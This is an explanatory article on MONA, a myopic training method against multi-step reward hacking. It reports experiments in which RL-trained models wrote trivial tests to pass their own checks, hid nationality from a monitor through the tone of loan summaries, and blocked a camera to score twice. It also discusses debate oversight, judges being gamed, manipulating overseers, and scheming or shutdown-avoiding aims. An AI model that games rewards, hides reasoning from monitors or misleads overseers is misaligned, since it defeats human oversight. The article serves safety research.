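Lindner told Filan that developers should choose the largest step in which the model could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. To find that size, they would need to analyse what the model could do in a given time and test how accurately the overseer judges work of different lengths. For example, a developer might score whether a research agent's approach is promising after an hour of work, instead of scoring its result after a day. Lindner added that the usual training of chatbots on human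 ratings is already close to MONA, because it typically optimises one response at a time.

A single click by an agent that uses a computer may be too small to judge sensibly, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest that each step could contain perhaps a hundred such actions. But the screen responds to every click, so by their paper's definition of a step, this is a horizon of up to a hundred steps with one score.

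The developer can instead keep the steps small and let training look several of them ahead. Farquhar and colleagues call this M-step myopia. The agent maximises

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … (M terms) + rᴬ

where the r terms are instantaneous rewards and rᴬ is the overseer's approval at the end of the M steps. MONA is the case M = 1. If M covers the whole episode and there is no approval, the formula is ordinary RL. In between, training finds the plan for the next M steps, and the overseer's forecast covers everything after that.

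A larger M usually makes the agent more capable and gives it more scope for multi-step hacks. But reward doesn't always rise with M, as in the earlier decision problem. Only perfect optimisation over the whole episode is guaranteed to give the highest total reward.

A horizon of M steps also doesn't rule out longer hacks, because the agent can still set one up by accident. Suppose the coding model has an extra turn in the middle, where it explains the tests to a colleague. Trivial tests are easier to explain, so explaining them scores 0.9, while explaining thorough tests scores 0.7. Assume the approval at the end of the horizon is the same in both cases.

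| Horizon | Credit for thorough tests | Credit for trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| M = 1 (tests only) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| M = 2 (tests and explanation) | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| M = 3 (tests, explanation and program) | 2.2 | 2.7 |

At M = 2, the reward for writing the tests doesn't include the program's score, but the model still learns to write trivial tests because they make the explanation easier. When it later writes the program, it only has to exploit those tests to carry out the hack.

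### Approval-directed agents and process supervision

In chess, Christiano's approval-directed agent would play the moves it expects its overseer to rate most highly, even if better ones exist. Farquhar and colleagues regard the approval term in MONA as a formal, testable version of this idea. However, Christiano's proposal describes how an agent makes decisions, while MONA only determines which scores train it, so a model trained with MONA might not make its decisions by predicting approval.

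The other idea behind MONA is process-based feedback, which scores each step of the work on its merits, whereas outcome-based feedback scores only the final result. *VeriGate* (2026) traces the use of step-level feedback for reasoning models to Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023. Developers usually use step-level feedback to make training more effective. A single mark for a long mathematical solution doesn't show which steps were good, so marks for individual steps give the model much more to learn from. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lightman and colleagues showed that this can work very well for mathematical reasoning.

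Lindner told Filan that the MONA project began as a study of process supervision, and that some people used to use that term for exactly what MONA does. Today, he says, it typically means rewarding each step but still optimising the sum of the rewards. Such training isn't myopic. In the coding example, each turn had its own score, but ordinary RL still taught the model to write trivial tests because it credited the tests with the program's score as well as their own.

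Researchers have proposed other ways to combine step scores, for reasons unrelated to myopia. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that learned to produce more and more "thinking" steps and fewer steps that attempted a solution, because the thinking steps raised its total. The paper recommends using the lowest step score instead of the sum. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) compares the sum with the product, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the scores are treated as independent probabilities. A model that is right 99% of the time gets 99 steps out of 100 correct on average, but has only a 37% chance of getting all of them right. Applied to the two-turn example, these rules give the following credit for the tests:

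| Rule | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Product | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Lowest score | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Own score only (MONA) | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Multiplying the scores or taking the lowest may well produce sounder reasoning than adding them, but both methods still favour the trivial tests, because the program's score affects the credit for the tests.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that summed step scores can even make a hack harder to find. As with the ransomware scanner, the agent gains by keeping a high-reward strategy and hiding the signs that the scorer penalizes.

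Even if a developer stops adding up the scores across steps, outcomes can still influence training through the scorer. Human marks for every step are expensive, so some developers derive step scores automatically from final results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of PRIME, which derives them from outcome labels and the model's own runs. A step can then score well simply because similar steps tended to come before a high final mark, even if nobody knows why. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that approval must not include step rewards "reverse-engineered from outcomes".

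## What have experiments found?

The example of a model that writes trivial tests for its own program comes from one of three experiments in which Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL. Both methods used the same rewards in each experiment and differed only in the horizon. The researchers designed all three settings so that a multi-step hack would earn more reward and be easy to recognise.

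| Setting | Steps per episode | What they trained | Runs per method | Result of ordinary RL | Result of MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 | Trivial tests, and programs that pass only those | Varied tests and working programs |
| Loan decisions | 2 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5 | Decisions based on nationality, passed on in disguise | Decisions that ignore nationality |
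| Camera Dropbox | Up to 50 | A small agent in a grid game | 10 (neural network version) | Blocks a camera and scores twice | Scores once, as intended |

Gemini 1.5 Flash is a Google language model from 2024.

### Coding with self-written tests

The coding data consisted of 1,149 short Python problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. Each problem came with ten to twenty reliable tests that were not used in the reward. Instead, a copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash that training did not change scored each of the model's own ten tests. A test got 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 points if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. The first turn's score was essentially the average of these points, so ten copies of one easy, correct test should get full marks.

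The score for the model's program was the share of those ten tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The quality of the tests counted only a tenth as much as passing them, so under ordinary RL, raising all ten from the worst quality to the best added no more reward than passing one extra test.

Gemini 1.5 Flash could already solve problems like these, so training had little to improve. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prompted it to act as a "bad programmer" and write incorrect solutions. They think the prompt subtly affected what the model tried during training. They report that without the prompt, ordinary RL still learns to hack and MONA still doesn't, but MONA also has nothing new to learn.

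Both models stopped making most of their obvious mistakes after 300 to 400 training updates. By then their tests had begun to differ. For a function that capitalises the first and last letter of each word, the ordinary RL model tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences, single letters and a lone space. After about 500 updates, the ordinary RL model typically wrote one trivial test and repeated it ten times. When the task was to sort a list, its test used a list already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA model's program called Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary RL model settled on programs that returned a constant.

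The ordinary RL model earned the higher reward in training, but the MONA model's programs did better on the reliable tests. Farquhar and colleagues also confirmed that both models tried the hack during training, so the MONA model didn't avoid it just by never coming across it. In the discussion below their blog post, they add that the MONA model's score on the reliable tests rose as training went on. That is encouraging, although the model had been told to program badly, which left it plenty of room to improve.

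The penalty for long programs probably made the hack more attractive. Once the trivial tests exist, a program that sorts the list would pass them too, so returning the list unchanged adds only 0.016 to the reward, by saving eight characters. Ordinary RL still learned to return the list unchanged.

### Loan decisions

For the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues generated applications that listed each person's age, income, expenses, occupation, education, gender and nationality. They counted it as correct to accept every Welsh applicant and reject every English one. The correct decision also agreed with the applicant's cash flow (whether income exceeded expenses) 70% of the time.

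The model was supposed to ignore nationality, both in its summary and in the decision it based on that summary. A frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash monitored each summary and deducted up to 1 point for direct or indirect references to nationality.

A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one earned −1. A model that used only cash flow could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and a higher score would mean that information about nationality was affecting its decisions. The ordinary RL model's decisions were nearly perfect. The MONA model was right about 70% of the time, roughly the best possible without nationality. The monitor penalized both models very little, by less than 0.002 on average.

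To check that nationality was causing the decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The decision that counted as correct stayed the same, so a model that ignored nationality should have done as well as before. The MONA model did, but the ordinary RL model's reward fell sharply, so it must have been using nationality.

It passed the information on through the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary described a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed the applicant's nationality to English, the summary warned that she had very little disposable income and that this needed careful consideration. Other negative summaries emphasized missing information, such as a credit history. Hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text is called steganography, and it worked here because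 the monitor checked for references to nationality, not for a gloomy tone.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether this hack needed both turns, since a slanted summary might sway any reader. They gave the summaries to a frozen model and compared its rewards with the trained model's. Early in ordinary RL, the frozen model did almost as well, which suggests that the slant alone was enough. Later the gap widened, and the researchers conclude that the trained model had found a better hack, in which it learned to read its own hints.

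This is plausible, but the widening gap is not conclusive. The MONA model also beat the frozen one without sending hints, and its lead was about half of its own reward. It wrote neutral summaries and learned to make good decisions from them. Better decision-making could also explain some of the ordinary RL model's lead.

Another experiment supports the finding that ordinary RL can produce hidden reasoning. *Do models say what they learn?* describes training a 7-billion-parameter language model on loan decisions with a simple built-in bias, such as approving every Canadian. The model learned to decide by nationality but rarely gave it as a reason. When the researchers changed the nationality but kept the model's written reasoning, about 85% of its recommendations stayed the same, so most of the bias was in the written reasoning, even though it was not stated there. The researchers describe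 this work as incomplete, and it is evidence about ordinary RL, not about whether MONA can prevent the problem.

### When approval depends on outcomes

In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues kept MONA's one-step horizon but changed the source of the approval. A frozen model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision was used as the summary's approval score.

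Because the frozen model never learns, the agent can't develop a private code with it. But the agent quickly learned to slant its summaries, and the frozen model responded to the slant much as a human reader might. The researchers changed the applicants' nationalities and again found that the decisions depended on them.

The result supports the warning from causal diagrams that a short horizon gives little protection if later outcomes affect the approval score. It also shows how easily a developer could make this mistake, since testing a summary on a trusted model seems like a sensible way to judge it. The test gives more reliable information about the reward than a guess would, which caused the problem in this experiment because the reward favoured using nationality.

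### The monitor with the wrong sign

In one loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model was rewarded for discussing nationality. The easiest way to get a high total reward was now to write "the applicant is Welsh" in the summary, which would have earned a bonus in the first turn and made the second turn easy. Yet the model trained with ordinary RL behaved much as before, still encoding nationality in the tone without mentioning it.

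According to the researchers, this happened because Gemini 1.5 Flash already tended not to mention nationality before this training. RL can only reinforce behavior that a model produces, so a model that almost never states the nationality has almost no chance to learn that doing so increases its reward.

Despite the accident, the loan experiment still shows that ordinary RL can teach a model to use forbidden information without mentioning it. The monitor's penalty for openness can't have caused the model to hide its reasoning, because the model did so even when the monitor rewarded openness.

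The loan task also provides less evidence about approval than it first seems to. The monitor's score was the only approval in this task, and it was almost always close to zero. MONA therefore had very little to train the summaries on, and they probably stayed similar to those the model wrote before training. MONA succeeded here because it didn't train the summaries on the reward for the decision. The task barely tested whether an overseer's foresight can teach a model something useful.

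### Horizons and noisy approval in a grid game

Camera Dropbox, based on a 2015 toy model by Stuart Armstrong, lets researchers vary the horizon and the quality of the approval separately. An agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid and pushes boxes towards a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the other end of the bottom row watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to push in only one box, but every box earns 1 point, so the agent can score more by blocking the camera with one box and then getting both into the hole. The penalty of 0.01 points per move is far too small to discourage this, because a second box makes up for 100 extra moves and an episode lasts at most 50.

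Farquhar and colleagues produced the approval score by working out how to play the game as intended, then calculating how promising each position was for an agent that played this way. They added random noise to these values to imitate a less reliable overseer. The game is small enough to solve by value iteration, a method that works backwards from later rewards to earlier actions. Each round accounts for one more future step, so stopping after M rounds gives a horizon of M steps.

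With exact approval, an agent with a one-step horizon played as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent blocked the camera from more and more starting positions. Noise in the approval made agents with short horizons more likely to fail the task, and they needed a longer horizon to do well. But even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough to make up for it and too short for the agent to learn to block the camera.

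The researchers also tried removing the approval. The agent then needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it hacked less than an agent whose approval had a noise level of 0.9, nearly as large as the reward for a box. Very unreliable approval can therefore be worse for safety than none, at least in this game.

The safe range of horizons exists because cheating takes more steps than playing properly. In a modified game with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera, depending on the version. The more it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. Larger grids lengthened both the hack and the honest solution but didn't change the overall pattern. A developer can't rely on finding such a range in practice, because it depends on the length of a hack that may be unknown. If cheating were quicker than doing the job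 properly, lengthening the horizon to make up for poor approval could lead the agent to hack before it had learned to do the job.

Farquhar and colleagues then repeated the basic comparison with a neural network and PPO, a widely used RL algorithm. On average over ten trials, ordinary RL learned to block the camera, and MONA learned to push in one box.

The researchers also used MONA to train a policy that already cheated every time. The policy unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many updates as training from scratch took. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces, because a method that only kept the agent from discovering the hack couldn't have helped an agent that already knew it. The published graph shows the best of three trials, but the others were similar.

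The approval in this game came from a known solution, though. A real overseer would have to estimate how useful each action was without one.

### A learned overseer

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, by the independent researcher Nathan Heath, begins to address this problem by replacing the exact approval with scores learned from examples. Heath first confirmed the published contrast between ordinary RL and MONA using data that the original team released, without rerunning the neural-network training.

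| | Ordinary RL | MONA with exact approval | MONA with the best learned overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Behaved as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 | 1,536 |

The learned overseers were simple classifiers, and the best one was trained on 512 examples. None of them brought back the strong hacking seen with ordinary RL. The main problem was that the agent usually failed the task. In the best run, it neither hacked nor behaved as intended in about 88% of cases.

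The last row of the table makes the zero in the last column hard to interpret. Heath's longest training run had 3,072 steps. If a training step is one move in the game, as is usual with this kind of software, then 1,536 steps are about 31 full-length episodes. An agent with so little practice may not have learned to do anything reliably, and blocking the camera to score twice is harder than scoring once. Heath acknowledges this and says the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent either to hack or to do its job.

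A fairer comparison would train ordinary RL for the same 1,536 steps. If that also produced no reward hacking, the short training would be enough to explain the result, with no need to attribute it to the learned overseer. Most settings also had only one run. The pilot therefore doesn't establish that learned approval preserves MONA's safety benefit, but it provides code that others can use to test this with longer training.

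### Longer tasks and newer models

Heath's study appears to be the only published follow-up test of MONA, and it doesn't involve a language model. This may be partly because the grid game is by far the easiest of the three settings to reproduce. Farquhar and colleagues released the game's code, but their language-model training used proprietary methods that they couldn't share in full. With so few attempts at replication, the lack of a known failure is weak evidence that the results would hold up elsewhere.

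The original team tried more realistic settings, but in the discussion of their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues say they found it very hard to get multi-step RL working on language models, even without MONA. They expected this had since become easier, but the core team had moved on to other work.

One unsuccessful experiment had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent had a private value for the item and earned the difference between that value and the price it paid. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary RL to teach the agents to collude, so that the one with the higher value would win for almost nothing. MONA, which trained on one auction at a time, was meant to prevent this.

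During ordinary RL, the agents tried several forms of collusion. In one, an opening bid of 0.0001 signalled a high limit and 0.01 a low one. These attempts earned higher rewards but never lasted, and the agents went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers blame the complicated training set-up. Because ordinary RL didn't settle on a hack, MONA had nothing to prevent. The three successful experiments show what MONA does when ordinary RL learns to hack, but not how often that happens in tasks that weren't designed to produce hacking.

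More recent work studies reward hacking in longer tasks but doesn't test MONA. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares related models on the same multi-step tool-use tasks and finds substantially more hacking in a model with more RL training. This fits the concern about ordinary RL, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a long horizon from the other effects of RL. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that hacking may become more pronounced over longer horizons, where a model can exploit the reward through a sequence of actions, but leaves this for future research.

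*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports a result that is less encouraging for MONA. The researchers trained a model on whole conversations, using scores from a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences). The scores kept rising, but performance on a separate evaluation, MindEval, first improved and then declined. Several of the tricks the model learned, such as stacking questions, also appeared when the researchers trained it on single replies. Some of the hacking in long conversations may therefore be single-step hacking, which MONA does not prevent.

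*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) also attributes hacking to capable models optimising an imperfect reward, and suggests that standard changes to credit assignment may not be enough to fix it. MONA changes credit assignment much more drastically than standard methods do, but its rewards for individual steps can still be imperfect.

The original language-model tasks have only two turns, so the model's horizon is either one step or the full task. As a result, nobody has yet tested on a language model whether a horizon in between would combine safety with usefulness. The overseer also has to forecast only once, from the first turn to the second, whereas a 40-step delivery job would require 39 forecasts. Mistakes might accumulate, or the agent might notice a bad step and correct it at the next one. The grid game has enough steps to show which happens, but its forecasts came from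 a solution the researchers had already worked out.

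## Can an overseer supply the foresight that the system is denied?

Except in a game that researchers have already solved, somebody has to make the forecasts that MONA relies on. In a 2020 essay against myopic training, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that this forecasting is a heavy burden and adds little safety, because an overseer who forecasts well enough to train a capable agent will bring back the dangers the short horizon was meant to remove. Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, disagreed in the comments. Farquhar and colleagues cite Ngo's essay as questioning the value of their approach.

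### Who has to make the forecast

In ordinary RL, an overseer only needs to recognise a good result, and training finds the actions that tend to produce it. With a one-step horizon, the overseer has to know in advance which actions will produce a good result, including any that use methods the agent has yet to discover. People also find it easier to judge a speech after seeing the audience's reaction than from the draft. Ngo concluded that the overseer would have to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a wide margin. He thought the handicap mattered less for agents that only propose ideas, such as scientific theories. Plans that take decades need forecasts under any method, since nobody can wait that long to give a reward.

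Shah accepted that this is a handicap, but replied that somebody has to predict which actions will turn out well. He didn't want the agent to do this, because nobody can be sure that its idea of a good result matches the overseer's. The overseer therefore has to make the predictions, possibly with the agent's help.

### Turning approval into a reward

Ngo also argued that approval is just a reward in another form. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's total score for action a in situation s, including any immediate reward. If the action leads to situation s′, where the agent can choose among actions a′, the equivalent reward is

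R = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest M(s′, a′) available)

This is the approval of the action minus the discounted value of the best approval available at the next step. After the last step there is nothing to subtract. The table applies the formula, with γ = 1, to the earlier example of a model that writes tests and then a program.

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the tests | 0.9 | 0.8 |
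| Best approval available for the program | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Converted reward for the tests | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Converted reward for the program | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Ordinary RL on the converted rewards favours thorough tests, just as MONA does. The same cancellation works over any number of steps, because each reward subtracts exactly what the best continuation will earn. Ngo inferred that if a reward function would make long-range scheming worthwhile, so would approval that accurately reflects each action's long-term value under that function.

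The conversion is correct, but Alex Turner, one of the researchers behind the power-seeking theorems, pointed out in the same discussion that it works for any scores, including random ones, which nobody expects to produce an agent that seeks power. The conversion alone therefore doesn't show that the scores are dangerous, since that depends on how the overseer arrives at them. Turner also said that the conversion isn't always possible if the reward may depend only on the situations reached. In the table, the converted reward penalizes trivial tests for making the next step easy, which a designer wouldn't normally think to do.

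Shah asked why anyone would want to convert approval, since it already solves the credit assignment problem of working out which earlier action earned a later reward. After the conversion, the agent has to solve that problem again by trial and error. Ngo agreed that the plain conversion would make training worse. He thought the advantage of ordinary RL is that an overseer who misjudged an early action can compensate with later rewards after seeing the results.

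The conversion also leaves more room for mistakes. Suppose the overseer doesn't realise that trivial tests make a perfect score possible, and subtracts 0.6 in both cases. The trivial tests now earn 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2, which is more than 0.9, so ordinary RL reinforces the hack. Training with a one-step horizon uses the approval scores directly, so it still favours thorough tests.

### How far a small error spreads

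Shah's main argument was that a small error in a reward function could make a catastrophic plan worthwhile, while a small error in approval probably wouldn't. His example was a boat-racing program that learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. An overseer judging each action would not have approved of the circling. He conceded that a person assigning rewards by hand would probably have stopped it too, and argued instead that people are better at judging actions than at assigning rewards.

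Simple arithmetic supports him when the errors are unrelated. If a useless action earns 0.05 more than it should and the agent can repeat it 400 times, the error adds up to 20 under ordinary RL without discounting. With a one-step horizon, the error can change the agent's choice only if the useless action's correct score is within 0.05 of the best alternative's.

Ngo replied that errors in approval can share a cause. If the overseer overrates some distant situation, they will overrate every action that leads towards it. In his example, an agent rewarded for each berry it collects has a reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, since both lead to more berries. An overseer who approves of whatever they expect to produce more berries will approve of the same things if they forecast correctly. Shah answered that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world for the sake of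 berries would disapprove. Ngo responded that an overseer who could notice this could equally well penalise it in an ordinary reward.

That response is only partly convincing. As the ransomware example showed, a penalty in ordinary RL can teach an agent to hide its actions, while under MONA the steps that hide them must earn approval themselves. But Ngo's point about shared causes stands, and the experiments so far barely address it. The grid game experiment added random noise to the approval. Lindner told Filan this was a fairly benign kind of error, because dangerous hacks are subtle and noise is unlikely to favour them. He was more concerned about systematic biases that happen to reward preparations for a hack. He didn't expect people to have such biases, but called it an open question.

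### Manipulating a forecast

Ngo also argued that an agent could manipulate an overseer through the overseer's own forecast. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To score the first paragraph, the overseer imagines how the book will continue. If they imagine it accurately, they take in the propaganda, come to like it and give the paragraph a higher score, which reinforces the plan.

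An overseer might not imagine the book in enough detail for this to work. Ngo argued that such an overseer also couldn't approve of other plans that depend on detail, such as making the right bolts months before a rocket needs them. That claim seems too strong, because an engineer can approve a bolt that meets a specification without picturing the launch, whereas propaganda presumably has to be read or vividly imagined before it persuades anyone.

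When Filan raised the example of the novel, Lindner agreed that such a policy could be optimal even under MONA. But he thought training was unlikely to produce it, because the argument starts with a model that already plans to deceive its overseer, and training changes a model in small steps, each of which has to earn approval.

Filan then described a case, which he admitted was unrealistic, where small steps would be enough. An AI that makes chemicals happens to produce one that leaves people slightly woozy and happy. The overseer predicts giving it a thumbs up after exposure, and so gives it one now. Each slightly stronger version earns a little more approval. Lindner replied only that the future reward was leaking into the approval and that the question was how often such cases would arise.

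Filan also gave a more ordinary example, in which an AI sets up a company or another program to pursue a goal. The overseer can check that the goal is right and expect good results without being able to tell what the company or program will do to get them. Lindner said that approving the AI's action for this reason amounts to giving the outcome reward early. He thought designers would have to avoid this, but he had no general method for doing so.

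### Waiting for the results

An overseer could avoid forecasting by waiting until the episode ends and then scoring each action separately, which Ngo called semi-myopia. Training still has a one-step horizon, but each action's score depends on what actually happened.

Suppose the delivery assistant can write an honest email or one that invents a deadline. The invented deadline makes the overseer slightly uneasy, but it persuades the supplier.

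| | Honest email | Misleading email |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's score when the assistant sends it | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Supplier's reply | Refuses | Agrees |
| Overseer's score after reading the reply | 0.3 | 0.9 |

By waiting, the overseer has reversed the preference and taught the assistant to mislead. The same thing can happen over many steps, because if a series of actions ends in a situation that wrongly impresses the overseer, they will raise the scores of all the actions that led there. Ordinary RL would also reinforce those actions, by passing the final reward back to them.

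Shah had suggested this kind of scoring in reply to the complaint that a myopic overseer can't look at consequences. Ngo objected that if a short horizon is meant to stop agents from working towards situations that overseers wrongly reward, nobody can defend its usefulness by letting overseers look at those situations before scoring. Shah agreed that an overseer worried about manipulation over some number of actions shouldn't wait for that many actions before scoring.

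Waiting can sometimes help. If the supplier discovers the lie and complains, an overseer who waited will see the complaint and give the email a lower score. Later events can also expose a plan, for instance if the agent abandons it as soon as somebody starts watching more closely. Semi-myopia therefore helps against bad behaviour that later events reveal, but it makes things worse when the results look good.

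MONA rules out semi-myopia, and the loan experiment with a frozen decision-maker showed why. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues to reduce sycophancy by showing overseers the simulated outcome of an AI's advice. Seeing that outcome can expose flattery, which is a single-step hack, but it also makes multi-step hacks possible again. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep relying on the overseer's foresight and to deal with single-step hacks by improving oversight.

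### Making the overseer stronger

Shah hoped to make the overseer more capable than the agent it trains. The overseer could be a person working with AI systems, and the agent a faster, cheaper system that never has to be more capable than the overseer. Lindner told Filan that he often imagines combining MONA with this kind of AI help for the overseer.

The simplest form is AI assistance, in which a model helps the overseer judge work, for example by pointing out its flaws. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes iterated amplification as building a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier subquestions. Recent experiments have focused on debate and critique, often comparing them with "consultancy", in which one model argues for a single answer.

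The results for human judges are encouraging but modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. With only two possible answers, guessing would give 50%. Combining several judges' votes, with unequal weights, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

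AI judges benefited less reliably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems, and debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. They acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

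In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This kind of improvement matters for MONA because the danger is an overseer who approves of something bad. Elasky and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

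The best format may depend on how much weaker the judge is than the models it oversees. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had models work through their disagreement together instead of competing. With one pair of models, this beat debate by 6.3% for the weakest judge but did about 3% worse for stronger ones.

Training against a judge is a harder test than asking for its verdict once, because the model being trained learns the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Accuracy reached 77.3%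 when the model was trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

Shah worked on this study, which is the best evidence so far for his side. But the training worked only after the team limited the critic to 150 words. In earlier runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training will probably learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. They also acknowledge that the limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

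Judges in all these experiments had to decide whether an answer was correct, not whether an action would prove useful many steps later. The success of an email, unlike the correctness of a proof, depends on how the supplier responds after the judge has read it. Ngo expected debates about actions to work much better if the judge could refer to later outcomes, and letting the judge do so would bring back semi-myopia.

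Better forecasts can also make an overseer easier to fool. An assistant that reliably predicts success without explaining how it will happen has the same flaw as the prediction market in the loan example. Debate has an advantage here because it rewards a critic for exposing bad methods, provided the critic can detect them.

Evan Hubinger, another participant in the 2020 discussion, suggested a version of amplification in which the amplified overseer produces its own answer and training pushes the agent to match it. The overseer never scores the agent's answers by their expected consequences, so the argument from the novel doesn't apply. Ngo called this a reasonable point, but doubted that agents trained this way could compete with others.

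### Where the two sides differ

Ngo and Shah agreed on several premises:

- Judging actions in advance is harder for an overseer than recognising good results.
- Perfect approval and perfect rewards would favour the same behaviour.
- Short-sighted training need not produce a short-sighted agent.
- An overseer less capable than the agent would probably have to score actions by how good their consequences seem.

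In that last case, Shah expected myopic training to be little or no better than ordinary RL at producing the right behaviour. MONA is more ambitious because it relies on overseers being able to judge plans they couldn't have devised themselves.

Shah and Ngo also agreed that their disagreement was over whether people can approve of actions without estimating the consequences. Shah thought people usually do. Most people, for example, don't work out the results before they reject killing one person to provide organs for five others. Ngo thought that if an agent can find new strategies, useful approval of its actions would have to be based on predicted outcomes, and that actual outcomes would then be more informative than predictions.

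An experiment could test this by giving overseers some steps known to be useful in a long task and others known to prepare for a hack. If AI assistance raises their approval of only the useful steps, an overseer can supply foresight without bringing back the hacks, as Shah hoped. If it raises their approval of both, Ngo was right.

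## Does short-sighted training make the system itself short-sighted?

Suppose the overseer's forecasts are good, and training with a one-step horizon teaches an assistant to write emails that get delivery dates moved. This training doesn't determine what the assistant is aiming at. One assistant might aim only to write an email that the overseer would approve of. Another might aim to have its user's goods arrive early for years to come, and write the same email because it serves that aim. Both earn the same scores, so training doesn't favour either.

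The two assistants show the difference between myopic optimisation and myopic cognition. Myopic optimisation describes how a developer trains a system, while myopic cognition means that the system's own aims don't reach beyond a short horizon. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that MONA removes incentives, not that it determines what the trained system will aim at.

### Planning ability and long-range aims

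A system can learn to plan even if its training never rewards a distant result. Language models first learn to predict the next token in text written by people, who usually write with a plan in mind. A solicitor's letter builds up to a demand, and a character in a novel may spend 300 pages getting revenge. A model that represents those plans predicts the text better, so training that scores one token at a time still teaches planning. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studying the internal workings of a model found that it can pick a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it.

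But picking a rhyme early helps the model finish the line, and doesn't show that it aims at anything after the poem. MONA relies on this ability to plan ahead, because an assistant can hardly earn approval for a useful first step without some grasp of what will be useful later. A better sign of a long-range aim would be an assistant accepting a lower score now to bring about something beyond its training horizon, when nobody has asked it to. In that case, its aims probably reach that far.

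### How long-range aims could arise

A model that can predict how far-sighted people behave can also behave like them. If a user asks it to run a business as a particular founder would, it may adopt the founder's plans for the next decade along with his management style. Further training on short tasks might make this rarer without eliminating it, just as safety training has not stopped users from finding prompts that get around a chatbot's restrictions.

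Long-range aims could also arise because they are simpler. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) asks why a model would come to aim at anything beyond the period over which training responds to an action's results, which under MONA is a single step. His basic answer is that goals don't have time limits by default. A model given five minutes to solve a maths problem may learn the goal "solve this problem", which doesn't expire when the five minutes are up. A goal with a deadline is more complicated, and developers may not know how to instil one.

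The model may measure time differently from its developers. Carlsmith suggests that it might learn to finish a job within 100 clicks. Those clicks could take a minute in a simulation, but months when real people take days to reply. He thinks this makes it more likely that the model will have aims that outlast the training period.

However, training penalises long-range aims whenever they reduce the short-term reward. In Carlsmith's example, a model spends its five minutes writing an appeal for the world to solve the problem within the next century, and earns a low reward because the problem is still unsolved. Some goals also have no long-range component. A model can aim to answer honestly without aiming at anything that happens afterwards.

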